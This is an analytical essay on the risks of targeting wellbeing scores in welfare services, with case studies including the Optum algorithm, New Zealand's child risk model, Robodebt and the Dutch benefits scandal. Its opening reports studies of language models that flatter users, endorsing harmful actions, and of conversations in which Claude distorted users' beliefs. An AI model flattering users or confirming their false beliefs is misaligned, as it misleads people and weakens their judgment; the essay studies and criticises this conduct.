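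*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the problem goes beyond one faulty update. It found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In its experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more and were keener to use it again. A service optimised for their ratings would therefore have learned to flatter other users.

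In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for more serious harm in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They searched for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a delusion or writing a message that the user sent to a partner without thinking it over. Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people talked about relationships and other personal matters. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. When there were signs that people had acted on what the model said, their ratings were generally below average, which suggests regret. However, people who had come to believe something false and acted on it still rated the model well.

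## Which groups does a wellbeing target neglect?

A service that maximises a wellbeing score can neglect people who were not surveyed, people whose answers make their lives look better than they are, and people whose gains would add too little to the total. These problems need different remedies. Records can also draw more official attention to a group than it wants, as many feared would happen when New Zealand tried to predict child abuse.

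### People the survey never asks

New Zealand's life satisfaction scores come from the General Social Survey, which the Office of the Auditor-General's *The Treasury's approach to reporting New Zealand's well-being* lists among the sources for the Treasury's wellbeing dashboard. According to Stats NZ's *User guide for the 2012 New Zealand General Social Survey* (2013), that year's survey covered people aged 15 and over in private homes. This left out prisoners, hospital patients, people in psychiatric institutions, residents of old people's homes and anyone living in a hotel, boarding house or hostel. It also left out people in remote places that interviewers could not reach cheaply. People with no fixed address were included only if they were staying in a private home.

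Some of these rules may have changed since, but the 2023 survey still asked one person aged 15 or over in each household its personal questions, according to Figure.NZ's *Overall life satisfaction among people in New Zealand*. Children under 15 therefore have no score. The separate 2023 disability survey left out people in hostels, hospitals and aged care, according to *17 percent of New Zealanders are disabled*, from Whaikaha, the country's ministry for disabled people.

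The 2023 census counted 112,496 homeless people, or 2.3% of the population, according to the OECD. The official definition is wide enough to include families who share a relative's house because they have nowhere else to go, and the survey could reach some of them. *New report exposes scale of homelessness across New Zealand* (Lynch, 2025) gives a figure of 4,965 people who had no shelter at all, and the survey would reach very few of them. RNZ (2026) reports that 33,192 children and young people were in severe housing deprivation on census night. The survey would exclude those under 15, even if they were staying with relatives.

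If a programme housed all 4,965 people without shelter and each gained 3 points of life satisfaction, the total gain would be almost 15,000 WELLBYs in a year. A survey of private homes would record none of it unless it happened to interview some of them in their new homes. Even a perfect survey would show the national average rising by only 0.003 points, because the gain is spread over 4.9 million people. That rise is too small to detect with about 8,000 interviews, which give a margin of error of roughly 0.04 points.

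The average can also rise when an unhappy person leaves the surveyed population. If a lonely widow who would have answered 3 moves into a care home, the average for private households goes up. An official probably wouldn't move her for that reason, but software trained on the average would score her move as a success, and would score support that kept her in her own home, still answering 4, as a failure.

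Small groups can be hard to measure even when a survey includes them. In 2012, 8,462 people took part in New Zealand's General Social Survey. Stats NZ calculated that an estimate of 10,000 people had a margin of error of 44%, and an estimate of 1,000 people a margin of 119%, so the true number could be close to zero. It also found that the 2008 and 2010 samples had given skewed results for poorer groups, including Pacific people, and drew a new sample. On the dashboard that tracks New Zealand's disability strategy, officials withhold figures based on too few answers. The figures withheld most often are those for Pacific disabled people, according to Whaikaha's *NZDS 2026 2030 outcomes monitoring dashboard baseline report*. The next General Social Survey runs until June 2027, so its figures won't be available before late that year.

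An agency might turn instead to official records, since prisons and hospitals keep track of everyone inside them. But these records mostly cover people's problems. Victoria University of Wellington's *Scrapping the national census raises data sovereignty and surveillance fears for Māori* (2025) points out that agencies tend to collect data on Māori when they are ill, struggling or in crisis, which gives a distorted picture of their lives. Te Kupenga, a survey designed from a Māori point of view, last ran in 2018. Using a language model to fill the gaps would also be risky, because such models misjudge life satisfaction in many poorer countries.

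### People who have learned to expect little

Someone in great hardship may still give answers that produce a good wellbeing score when interviewed. Amartya Sen, whose work inspired the Living Standards Framework, rejected happiness as a measure of wellbeing partly for this reason. In her LibreTexts chapter *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes his remark that a hungry, homeless and sick person can rank high in happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies".

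Philosophers disagree about what adaptation is. Jon Elster compares it to the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. People unconsciously stop wanting what they cannot have, because wanting it hurts. His definition does not depend on any view of which lives are good. Nussbaum judges preferences by a list of things that every person should be able to do and be. One of her examples is Jayamma, an Indian labourer who supported her children and did all the housework while her husband spent his wages on himself. Jayamma did not think this was wrong, or waste time wishing for anything else. Nussbaum holds that injustice and habit have deformed such preferences. Serene Khader proposes a narrower test, on which a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions, and would not have formed in better ones.

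A benefits office that used Jayamma's score would have two reasons to pass her over. She might answer 7, which would suggest that she needs little. And because she already calls her life good, a real improvement might barely change her answer.

It is unclear how often this happens. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's study of British people born in 1970, which found that the choice to stay in education at 16 depended heavily on earlier deprivation, even among those who were free to stay. The study is good evidence that hardship lowers ambitions, but it does not show that it raises satisfaction. David Clark, who studied adaptation in developing countries, found only limited support for the argument.

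Outsiders can also see adaptation where there is none. Khader warns that they may mistake a practical obstacle for a state of mind, overlook a sensible compromise, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class. A woman who stays with a violent husband may know that he is wronging her but have nowhere else to live. New Zealand's Pacific people, who report high wellbeing despite poor housing, may have lowered their expectations of housing, or they may have close families and churches that do much to make up for it. Their scores are consistent with both explanations.

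### Are disabled people's reports simply right?

Disability is the usual test case. Many disabled people report a high quality of life although others expect them to be miserable. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the "disability paradox". *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic* cites Bach and Tilton, who found that people with complete tetraplegia after an injury reported nearly as much life satisfaction as people in good health, or even more.

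Disabled people who rate their lives more highly than onlookers do may have adapted, or they may be right and the onlookers wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) observes that the common view of disability as a misfortune came from a focus on the disability itself, not from attention to the harm that buildings, attitudes and institutions do to disabled people. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that a disability may be good, bad or indifferent for someone, depending on what else is in their life. She also defends the testimony of people who value being disabled (*The Minority Body*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). On Sen and Nussbaum's account, a preference is adaptive only if the thing preferred is worse than the alternatives. A critic who dismisses this testimony as adaptive therefore already assumes that disability is worse, and cannot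 use the dismissal to prove it.

This reply is convincing up to a point. It gives an office no reason to lower a disabled person's wellbeing score of 8 just because the staff can't imagine being happy in a wheelchair. But it doesn't show that disability never makes anyone worse off, since a person can truthfully report a good life and still be right to want less pain.

Disabled people in New Zealand are, in general, less satisfied with their lives than others. In the country's 2023 survey, 43% of disabled people rated their life satisfaction at 6 or below, against 17% of others, according to Figure.NZ's *Overall life satisfaction among people aged 15 and over in New Zealand*. Those figures count severe anxiety and depression as disabilities, and these go with low satisfaction almost by definition. Whaikaha's *Appendix* uses a narrower definition that leaves them out, and covers only people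 aged 15 to 64. The gap is still large, with 57% of disabled people answering 7 or more, against 80% of others. Disabled people were also about twice as likely to lack money for everyday needs (22% against 10%) and more likely to have met discrimination in the past year (36% against 23%). Poverty and discrimination may explain much of the difference in satisfaction.

Any adaptation is therefore far from complete, and a target based on life satisfaction would not overlook disabled people as a group, though it could still overlook some of them. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites studies in which some people's wellbeing declined for a long time after they became disabled, with steeper falls among the young and the old than among the middle-aged. Averaging people who recovered with people who didn't gives a figure that describes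 neither group accurately.

Two men who use wheelchairs might both rate their wellbeing 8. One has a ramp, a job and a choir. The other has not left his flat since spring and no longer minds. Their scores would not show the difference, but the office could find it by asking where each man had been that week.

### When the total favours a larger group

When people under-report how much a service helps them, the harm depends on who else is competing for help. Suppose a service has 500 places. Group A is large, and each member who gets a place gains 0.5 points of life satisfaction and reports the gain accurately. Group B has 100 people. Each would gain 1.0 points but report only 0.2, because they were already telling interviewers they were fine.

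| Who gets the places | Recorded gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people from group A | 250 | 250 |
| 400 from group A and all 100 from group B | 220 | 300 |

A system that maximises the recorded gain will give every place to group A. This will do 50 points less good than it could have, but will look like the better choice in the system's own figures. A bigger survey would not help, because it would only measure the misleading 0.2 more precisely. Once the service stops taking people from group B, it also stops collecting evidence about what it could do for them.

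A small group can lose even when everyone reports accurately. Suppose the people in group B report their full gain of 1.0 points, but they need interpreters and home visits, so each takes up three places. Helping all 100 would use 300 places and produce 100 points, and the other 200 places would produce another 100 points in group A. That total of 200 is less than the 250 from helping group A alone, so the system would help only group A, even with correct figures for everyone's gain. If that result seems wrong, the objection must be that people in group B have a claim to help that does not depend on how many places they need.

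### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Optum's tool hid some American patients' medical needs because it ranked patients by predicted costs instead. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the tool's scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for a programme of extra care, with more nursing time and easier access to appointments.

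At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The gap arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, due partly to having less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that if the hospital replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, the Black share of the patients selected would rise from 18% to 47%.

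The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. In October 2019 New York's health and insurance regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, and told it to stop using the tool unless it could show that the tool did not discriminate. Obermeyer and others later published a guide advising organisations to write down what a model ought to predict and compare that with what it actually predicts.

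Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault because hospitals had a second, better measure of need in blood tests and diagnoses. A service that maximised life satisfaction would often have no such measure. If one group habitually reported smaller gains than it experienced, an auditor with only the scores would conclude that the model worked equally well for everyone.

### New Zealand's child maltreatment model

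In 2012 researchers at the University of Auckland built a model for New Zealand's social development ministry to find young children at risk of abuse and neglect. The model predicted an event instead of maximising a score, so it was not strictly a wellbeing target. But the ministry hoped to use it to direct help, and the model relied on a record of harm in place of the harm itself.

The model predicted whether a child would have a substantiated finding of maltreatment by the age of five, meaning that someone had investigated and found clear evidence of abuse or neglect. A maltreated child whom nobody reported had no such finding, so the model learned to treat that child as safe.

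The researchers linked benefit and child protection records for 57,986 children whose families had received a benefit before the child turned two. These children were about a third of all those born between January 2003 and June 2006. The model used 132 facts, mostly about the child's caregiver and the caregiver's partner, such as criminal records and time spent on unemployment benefit. It produced a new score whenever the family began a new spell on benefits, for instance because a partner moved out.

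The model was fairly accurate by the usual standards. Given one child with a finding and one without, it would score the child with the finding higher 76% of the time, which the University of Auckland's *Vulnerable children* (2012) compares to the accuracy of mammograms. Dare's *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment* (2013) reports that 48% of the children in the top tenth of scores had a finding by age five, against about 2% in the bottom tenth. Slightly more than half of the children in the top tenth therefore had no finding. The children whom the model rated most at risk made up 5% of all New Zealand children and included 37% of those who would have a finding, so nearly two-thirds of the recorded cases were outside this group.

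#### Why Māori families might draw extra scrutiny

Suppose parents mistreat one child in ten in each of two communities. Teachers, doctors and social workers watch the first community closely and detect 60% of the cases, but they detect only 30% in the second. The records will show maltreatment rates of 6% and 3%, and a model trained on them will rate families in the first community as twice as dangerous. If officials then visit those families more often, they will find still more cases there, and the false difference between the communities will grow in the next version of the model.

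Nevil Pierse, a public health statistician who reviewed the project for the ministry, warned that the model would at best repeat what the child protection agency already believed, including its biases (McLean, *Call to stop child abuse risk modelling study*). It might also lead officials to pay less attention to families with the means to hide abuse or fight an investigation. The first version did not rate families without benefits, although they accounted for 17% of the children with findings.

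The New Zealand Family Violence Clearinghouse's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* (2015) reports that advocates and academics feared the scores would stigmatise Māori and people on benefits. The ministry commissioned a separate review of the ethical issues for Māori. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Our publications* summarises a study that followed 56,904 children born in 1998 and found large differences between ethnic groups in both recorded maltreatment and contact with child protection. Poverty could raise the actual rate of maltreatment in some communities while closer scrutiny raises the recorded rate, and the records alone cannot separate the two effects.

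Dare's ethical review concluded that the model was justified if the ministry followed 17 recommendations. It recommended that families be free to refuse help, that only senior, trained staff see the scores, and that staff understand that these families had done nothing wrong and most never would. Dare also wanted the databases to cover as many children as possible. That would end the exclusive focus on people who claim benefits, but it would also put other families under observation.

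#### The study of 60,000 newborns

The ministry next proposed to calculate scores for about 60,000 babies born in 2015 and check after two years which had come to the authorities' attention. Anne Tolley, the new minister, read the plan in November 2014 and wrote on it, "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats". She stopped the work at once, and the story became public the following July.

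Tolley had understood that officials would watch babies at high risk and withhold help. *Governing by Algorithm?* (Bukowitz and O'Loughlin, 2022) says that the ministry did not intend this. Dare replied at the time that the children would have received exactly the same services without the study. Dare seems to be right about this, and such a study was the obvious way to test whether the model worked before anyone relied on it. But Tolley also doubted that the public would accept the model, and she could not imagine an official knocking on a family's door to tell them they had a propensity for violence.

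The ministry's two academic reviewers disagreed as well. Pierse called the research an "excuse for inaction" on poverty, violence and addiction, and thought it made little sense to reserve useful help for families with high scores. Aron Shlonsky, a professor of social work, found the plan very compelling and expected scores to reduce the bias of individual social workers. However, Shlonsky worried that successful targeting might lead to cuts in services for everyone else.

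#### The reply from Allegheny County

The model's lead developer, Rhema Vaithianathan, later built a similar tool for Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff have used it since 2016 to help decide which reports of suspected abuse to investigate. To check the tool against something other than child protection records, the developers linked its scores to data from a children's hospital. According to the centre's summary, children with high scores were much more likely to go to hospital with injuries, including from abuse and self-harm. This is a good answer to the objection that such a model predicts only official suspicion, because injuries do not depend on a social worker's opinion. The scores were especially sensitive to the risks facing White children, and the developers concluded that the county might be protecting those children too little.

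Crampton (2023), in *The stakes are too high for this much stupidity*, argues most strongly for using the risk scores. Citing a talk by Vaithianathan, Crampton writes that the scores reduced hospital admissions among children by a third in a later randomised trial. They also led to more high-risk White families getting help and fewer low-risk Black families having to deal with child protection. Crampton blames Tolley for denying New Zealand children the same benefit.

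If a trial shows fewer children in hospital, that counts for more than any measure of accuracy. But the American tool advises staff about children who have already been reported, whereas the New Zealand study would have rated babies at birth. Allegheny has moved closer to rating at birth since 2020 with Hello Baby, a programme that uses a model to decide which families qualify for more intensive support, though families can also refer themselves. The hospital check used Pennsylvania's records, so someone would have to repeat it in New Zealand to find out whether the records there exaggerate the danger in Māori homes.

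### Does an individual score fit Māori wellbeing?

A life satisfaction score describes one person, but many Māori understand wellbeing through whānau, the extended family, and through ties to ancestors, descendants and land. He Ara Waiora, the Treasury's companion framework, reflects this understanding. The Salvation Army's *Māori Wellbeing* (2025) uses the framework to group social statistics under headings that include reciprocity and social cohesion, identity and belonging, and prospects across generations.

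A defender of the score could reply that people already take family and land into account when they rate their satisfaction. If a woman's whānau is falling apart or her people have lost their land, she will probably be less satisfied and say so. The score would then count both in proportion to how much they matter to her, without any official deciding what Māori ought to value.

If a council buys a stretch of ancestral coast from a tribal group for a generous sum, the group's members may report more satisfaction for years after the sale, while the people who lose most are grandchildren who have not been born. A language can also die out over sixty years with little change in reported satisfaction, because each generation has fewer speakers and those who never learned it may not miss it. If these losses matter in themselves, adding up the satisfaction of the people alive today will not capture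 them.

The score also accounts poorly for obligation. One of the centre's publications, a 2019 study, used interviews with six Māori who had cared for whānau members through illness to find dimensions of health and sickness that Western economic measures leave out. Six interviews cannot show what Māori in general think, but they can reveal what is missing from a questionnaire. Duty to whānau may be missing, since a man who gives up his job to nurse an uncle may give low ratings for the same reason as the daughter who looked after her father with dementia.

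Te Kupenga dealt with some of this by asking Māori adults how well their whānau (extended family) was doing, as well as how satisfied they were with their own lives. That makes it a better source on how Māori are faring. But before a system could maximise both answers, officials would have to decide how much weight to give the whānau's wellbeing relative to a person's own satisfaction.

### Does extra weight for the worst off solve the problem?

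Philosophers call it prioritarianism when a gain counts for more the worse off the person who receives it. A service could adopt the idea by maximising

the sum, over everyone it helps, of (weight × gain),

where the weight rises as the person's starting score falls. One simple choice is to divide 7 by the starting score. A point then counts once for someone who starts at 7 and about 2.3 times for someone who starts at 3.

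This weighting works well for people whom an unweighted total neglects. In the earlier case, everyone reports accurately but each person in group B takes up three places. If group B starts at 3 and group A at 7, group B's weighted gain is 2.3 × 1.0 ÷ 3, or about 0.8 per place, against 0.5 for group A, so the service will help group B first. It will do less good by the unweighted total, and the government will have to defend that, but it will no longer leave out the people with the worst lives for needing more places.

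The same weights do very little for people who have adapted. If the members of group B are really at 3 but report 7, they get no extra weight, and their recorded gain stays at 0.2. Even an office that knew their true position and gave them a weight of 2.3 would count their gain as only 0.47, just under group A's 0.5. People the survey never reaches have no score to weight. Extra weight would not have corrected Optum's costs either, and in a child protection model it could make matters worse by sending still more officials to families with inflated scores.

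Weights can also magnify other faults in the measure. A client who answers 3 because of a bad day, or because they have heard how the formula works, gets more than twice the weight of one who answers 7. The office could instead base the weights on circumstances such as income, housing or disability, which are harder to fake and do not change just because people get used to them. The widower with the cleaning job would then move up the list because of his payslips, much as he did under the old rule.

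## What do legal entitlements protect that a wellbeing score does not?

A legal entitlement gives a person a way to hold an official to a rule. A wellbeing score can show that a service does a lot of good on average, but someone the service has refused can't use that score to challenge the refusal. Entitlements have failings too. Many people never claim what the law gives them, and an office can follow every rule while its clients live in cold houses.

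### What could a refused applicant dispute?

Suppose a woman with severe arthritis asks the imaginary benefits office for a walk-in shower that costs £4,000. The model predicts that in a year her life satisfaction will be 6.90 without the shower and 6.98 with it. Her predicted gain is 0.08 points, or 0.02 per £1,000, which is below the cut-off of 0.03, so the office refuses.

An ordinary grant scheme might give a shower to anyone who cannot climb into a bath unaided and has savings below £10,000. An applicant could read that rule and know roughly whether she qualified before applying. An office that ranks applicants by their predicted gain in wellbeing can publish its formula too, but she can't work out her own predicted gain from it. The cut-off also depends on who else applies, so an application that fails in November might have succeeded in March.

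Either office can easily notify her of its decision, but useful reasons are harder to give. If one office tells her that she has £12,400 in savings, she can check her bank statement. If the other tells her that people like her gain 0.08 points on average, she can check little except the facts in her file. The file might say that she lives with her daughter when she lives alone. Under the savings rule, she would know which way a correction would push the decision. With the model, living alone might raise her predicted gain, because nobody else can help her wash, or lower it, because people living alone have reported smaller gains from such equipment.

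At a hearing she would want to explain that the shower would change her life. A doctor can confirm that she cannot climb into a bath, but nobody can confirm the 0.08, because it is the difference between her future score with the shower and her future score without it, and only one of the two can be measured.

In Britain an independent tribunal can reconsider a benefit claim from scratch and substitute its own decision, and it could do so under the bath rule. If the law told the office to follow the model's ranking, the tribunal could check that staff had entered the claimant's details correctly, but it would have no better estimate to replace the model's. She could also ask a higher court for judicial review, in which a judge considers whether an authority acted lawfully. That would help if the model used a forbidden factor such as race, or if parliament had never authorised the ranking.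 Her main objection is probably that a woman with arthritis should be able to wash whether or not it makes her happier, and only parliament can act on that objection.

The remedies differ as well. If she wins under the grant rule, the office buys the shower and spends more. If the budget is fixed, the money for her shower comes from whoever was just above the cut-off, and that person was not at the hearing. The legal theorist Lon Fuller called such problems polycentric and thought courts were badly suited to them. He compared them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension everywhere.

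Existing services ration help too. Nobody has a right to a particular council house, and hospitals treat urgent cases first. But a housing applicant can usually read the points scheme, add up her points and show the council any it missed.

Legal entitlements often fall short of the ideal in practice. *You reap what you code* (2023), by the British child poverty charity CPAG, notes that judges have repeatedly criticised benefit letters for omitting basic information such as the legal power behind a decision. Claimants normally have one month to dispute a decision, or up to 13 months if they have a good reason for the delay.

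It also matters whether the hearing comes before or after payments stop. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required states to hold a hearing before ending welfare payments, because someone cut off by mistake may have nothing to live on while waiting. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend this requirement to disability benefits. It told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. Judges therefore do weigh costs and benefits, but they do it for a whole class of decisions, and everyone in the class then gets the same protection. An office that maximised a wellbeing score would have reason to consider whether each person's hearing was worth the money.

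### Rights as limits on totals

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps. If a person has a right to something, the government wrongs them by withholding it, even if withholding it would make people better off overall. He accepted that a legislature may create a subsidy simply because it expects good results. But once the subsidy is law, anyone who meets the conditions can claim it as a right, and a judge should not ask whether paying this claimant serves the original purpose.

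Dworkin also argued that totals can count the wrong things. Suppose a city opens a hostel for 15 homeless men, who each gain 1 point of life satisfaction, while a thousand neighbours each lose 0.02 points. The men gain 15 points in total and the neighbours lose 20, so a city maximising total life satisfaction would close the hostel. If the neighbours' loss comes from noise, it should probably count. If it comes from contempt for homeless people, Dworkin would exclude it, because counting it would make the men's treatment depend on what others think they deserve. A life satisfaction score cannot distinguish these causes, since a neighbour kept awake by noise might give the same answer as one who despises the men.

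Robert Nozick made a stricter argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even reducing rights violations. An official may not violate one person's rights to prevent five similar violations elsewhere. Nozick's reason was that people live separate lives. When an office takes something from the widower to pay for other people's therapy, no larger person experiences both the loss and the gain.

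Nozick's theory is hard to use in defence of benefit claimants, however, because he regarded taxes on earnings as on a par with forced labour. His theory would give protecting taxpayers from having to fund benefits priority over protecting the widower from the model. Defenders of welfare rights can borrow the idea of a side constraint, but they need another argument, perhaps Dworkin's, to show that a claim to public money can be one.

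Utilitarians, who judge actions or rules by how much they add to total wellbeing, can support rights. John Stuart Mill held in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that society should defend people's rights for the sake of general utility, above all because nobody can plan a life without security. On the earlier figures, refusing grants to 100 people like the widower and spending the money on therapy would gain about 270 WELLBYs in the first year. In a town of 100,000, a secure entitlement would match that gain if it raised each resident's life satisfaction by 0.0027 points. That is plausible, since anyone might need the grant one day, but researchers would need to survey about 8.6 million people with the entitlement and as many without it to detect such a small effect. The utilitarian case for rights may well be correct, but an office could not confirm it from its wellbeing scores.

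The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to keep a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. The usual answer is that officials often misjudge when an exception would do more good. The evidence on noisy scores and uncertain treatment effects supports this answer, because an office that overrode a rule whenever its model predicted a gain would often be wrong. But the answer gets weaker as predictions improve. If a model could predict everyone's gains perfectly, including the effects of insecurity, a utilitarian would have little reason to bind the office to rules, but Dworkin and Nozick would object to overriding people's entitlements as strongly as before.

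### Could a score capture fair treatment?

Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer argued in *Introducing Procedural Utility* (2004) that people care about how a decision is made as well as what they get from it. Self-employed people, for example, tend to be more satisfied with their work than employees with similar pay and hours, apparently because they value having no boss. In Switzerland, Frey and Stutzer found higher life satisfaction in cantons where citizens had more opportunities to vote directly on laws. Foreigners, who live under the same policies but cannot vote, gained less. However, later work by David Dorn and colleagues did not find a robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction in newer Swiss data.

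Research on courts is closer to the case of the benefits office. E. Allan Lind and colleagues interviewed people involved in American personal injury cases and found that their sense of fairness depended much more on their impression of the procedure than on how much they won or how long the case took.

If fair treatment makes people more satisfied, a wellbeing score should partly reflect it, and an office that maximised the score would have a reason to be fair. This is the best support for the view that a system maximising wellbeing needs no separate rules on fairness. But the office might also raise satisfaction by letting people speak without giving them any influence. In a 1990 experiment, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could change nothing, and some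 not at all. Students who spoke too late to have any influence still thought the procedure fairer than did those who never spoke. A system that learned from satisfaction scores could therefore come to favour sympathetic hearings that cannot change a decision, since they produce much of the benefit with little effort.

Fair procedures can also make people unhappy. Suppose an appeal lowers a claimant's satisfaction by 0.3 points for six months, because she worries about it and has to relive her illness in front of strangers. Even if she wins, the extra money may not raise her score by as much. An office that aims to raise scores would then have reason to talk her out of appealing, even though she might think the ordeal worthwhile in order to be believed.

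### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal are the best-known cases of automated welfare going wrong, but neither government was trying to maximise wellbeing. Australia was pursuing debts, and the Netherlands was pursuing fraud. The cases are evidence of what happens when a government drops procedural protections, but they are not evidence that wellbeing targets have the same effect.

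Australia's Robodebt system, which ran on a large scale from 2016 to 2019, compared people's benefit records with their annual income from the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the software divided the annual figure by 26. If a student received benefits for six months with no other income, then left benefits for a job and earned A$26,000 by the end of the year, the software assigned her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those when she had earned nothing. This made it look as if she had hidden earnings, and the government asked her to prove otherwise, which could require payslips from years before. If she could not, the government treated the apparent overpayment as a debt.

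This removed several protections. The government applied an averaging rule that was not in the law, the letters did not properly explain the calculation, and people had to disprove debts that nobody had established. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". The government refunded and cancelled debts, paid A$112 million in compensation under the first settlement, and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026) reports that an inquiry found the scheme had caused suicides.

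People could appeal throughout, and some won. Terry Carney, who sat on the tribunal for benefit cases, ruled several times in 2017 that averaging did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed against these rulings nor changed the scheme, so they protected only the people who had brought the cases. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, others with the same kind of debt could not find out that it had rejected the method. The scheme stopped only after the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019.

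### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and expected them to pay the rest. For years it reclaimed the whole allowance if a parent had made a small mistake. A mother with childcare costs of €10,000 might receive €8,000 and owe the remaining €2,000. If she could prove she had paid €1,800 of her share but not the other €200, she could have to return all €8,000. Officials treated many such parents as fraudsters and refused them ordinary repayment plans.

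From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning risk model to choose applications for closer checks. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the model counted non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials who checked the chosen files got no explanation of the scores. An early estimate put the number of wrongly accused parents at about 26,000, and the authorities have since recognised roughly 40,000 people as victims. Each can receive at least €30,000. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

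Here too, the victims had a right to go to court. But the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so many parents appealed and lost. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the report of the parliamentary inquiry, criticised the judges as well as the ministers, officials and legislators. A right to appeal gives little protection if the rule itself is disproportionate and the judges think they have to apply it.

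A wellbeing survey of people who had just received a Robodebt letter or a Dutch repayment demand would surely have found distress well before either government admitted a mistake. That finding would have given ministers a reason to check whether the debts were lawful, which the survey itself would not have shown.

### New Zealand's law of 2026

New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act, passed in May 2026, took effect on 1 July, the same day as the repeal of the government's wellbeing duties. The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026) explains that the ministry can now approve an automated system to "make any decision" under specified provisions. Earlier law allowed this only for particular tasks.

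The new systems apply entitlements and do not rank people by predicted gain. The law still determines who qualifies for a benefit, and *Modernising our processes*, from the ministry's benefits service, Work and Income, promises that software will make only decisions that follow set criteria and need no discretion. New Zealand therefore tests how well automation preserves entitlements, and only indirectly tests wellbeing targets. The legal power is broader than this promise, however, and the ministry's own automation standard also covers systems that find patterns through machine learning.

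The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* sets out the safeguards that the new law builds on:

- The ministry must tell people that software made a decision, explain how, and show them how to challenge it.
- A person must carry out any review.
- People keep the same rights of appeal as they would have against a decision by staff.
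- Staff may replace an automated decision with one that is more favourable to the claimant.

In law, a claimant in New Zealand has far more protection than the woman who wanted a shower, but much depends on what happens when the claimant does nothing. Previously, if a caregiver did not reply to a letter about a child turning 18, the ministry assumed the child was still dependent and kept paying until the end of the year. Now software removes the child from the caregiver's benefit unless the caregiver replies. The ministry expects this to save about $20.5 million over five years. Some of the savings will come from families whose child had already left school and found work, and some from parents who missed the letter.

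Critics usually understate the government's case for automation. More than 900,000 people receive the Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating bills, without having to apply, because software grants it automatically. According to the impact statement, granting it by hand would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. Automatic payment also spares people an interview that some find humiliating.

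### Did automation cause the wrongful suspensions?

In 2026, thousands of New Zealanders wrongly had their payments stopped under an earlier law. Since March, that law had required annual checks on about 330,000 people, and those who did not return a form in time lost their payments until they replied. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), 16,270 people on a state or veteran's pension had their Winter Energy Payment affected because the law had no clause protecting it. A processing backlog led to wrongful suspensions for another 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 on supplementary help, such as housing support. The average amount owed was $390 in the first group and $140 in the second. Some people got their benefit back before the next payment was due.

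The ministry had expected about a third of those who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did. Staff would have to assess each of these changes, so 137,000 reviews would mean up to 64,000 more forms than expected. A fault also stopped the emails that tell people they have a new message.

In its findings, the ministry attributes the wrongful suspensions to the gap in the law and the backlog, and does not mention automated decisions as a cause. But in May 2025 the Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* (2025) explained that automated decisions would suspend and later cancel benefits when people did not respond. The Ministry of Social Development's *Mandatory reviews detailed design* also says payments would stop automatically at the review date. If the system counted only processed forms, it would treat an unread form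 in the queue the same as one that had never arrived. Software therefore probably made many of the wrongful suspensions, because staff had not caught up and nobody had programmed it to wait for them. No official source gives the number of wrongful suspensions made by software.

Work and Income's *Mandatory Review for Accommodation Supplement* tells staff that if this housing payment stops because a person did not reply to a review, nearly all of their other help stops too, apart from a list of exceptions. After eight weeks, most people have to apply again from the beginning.

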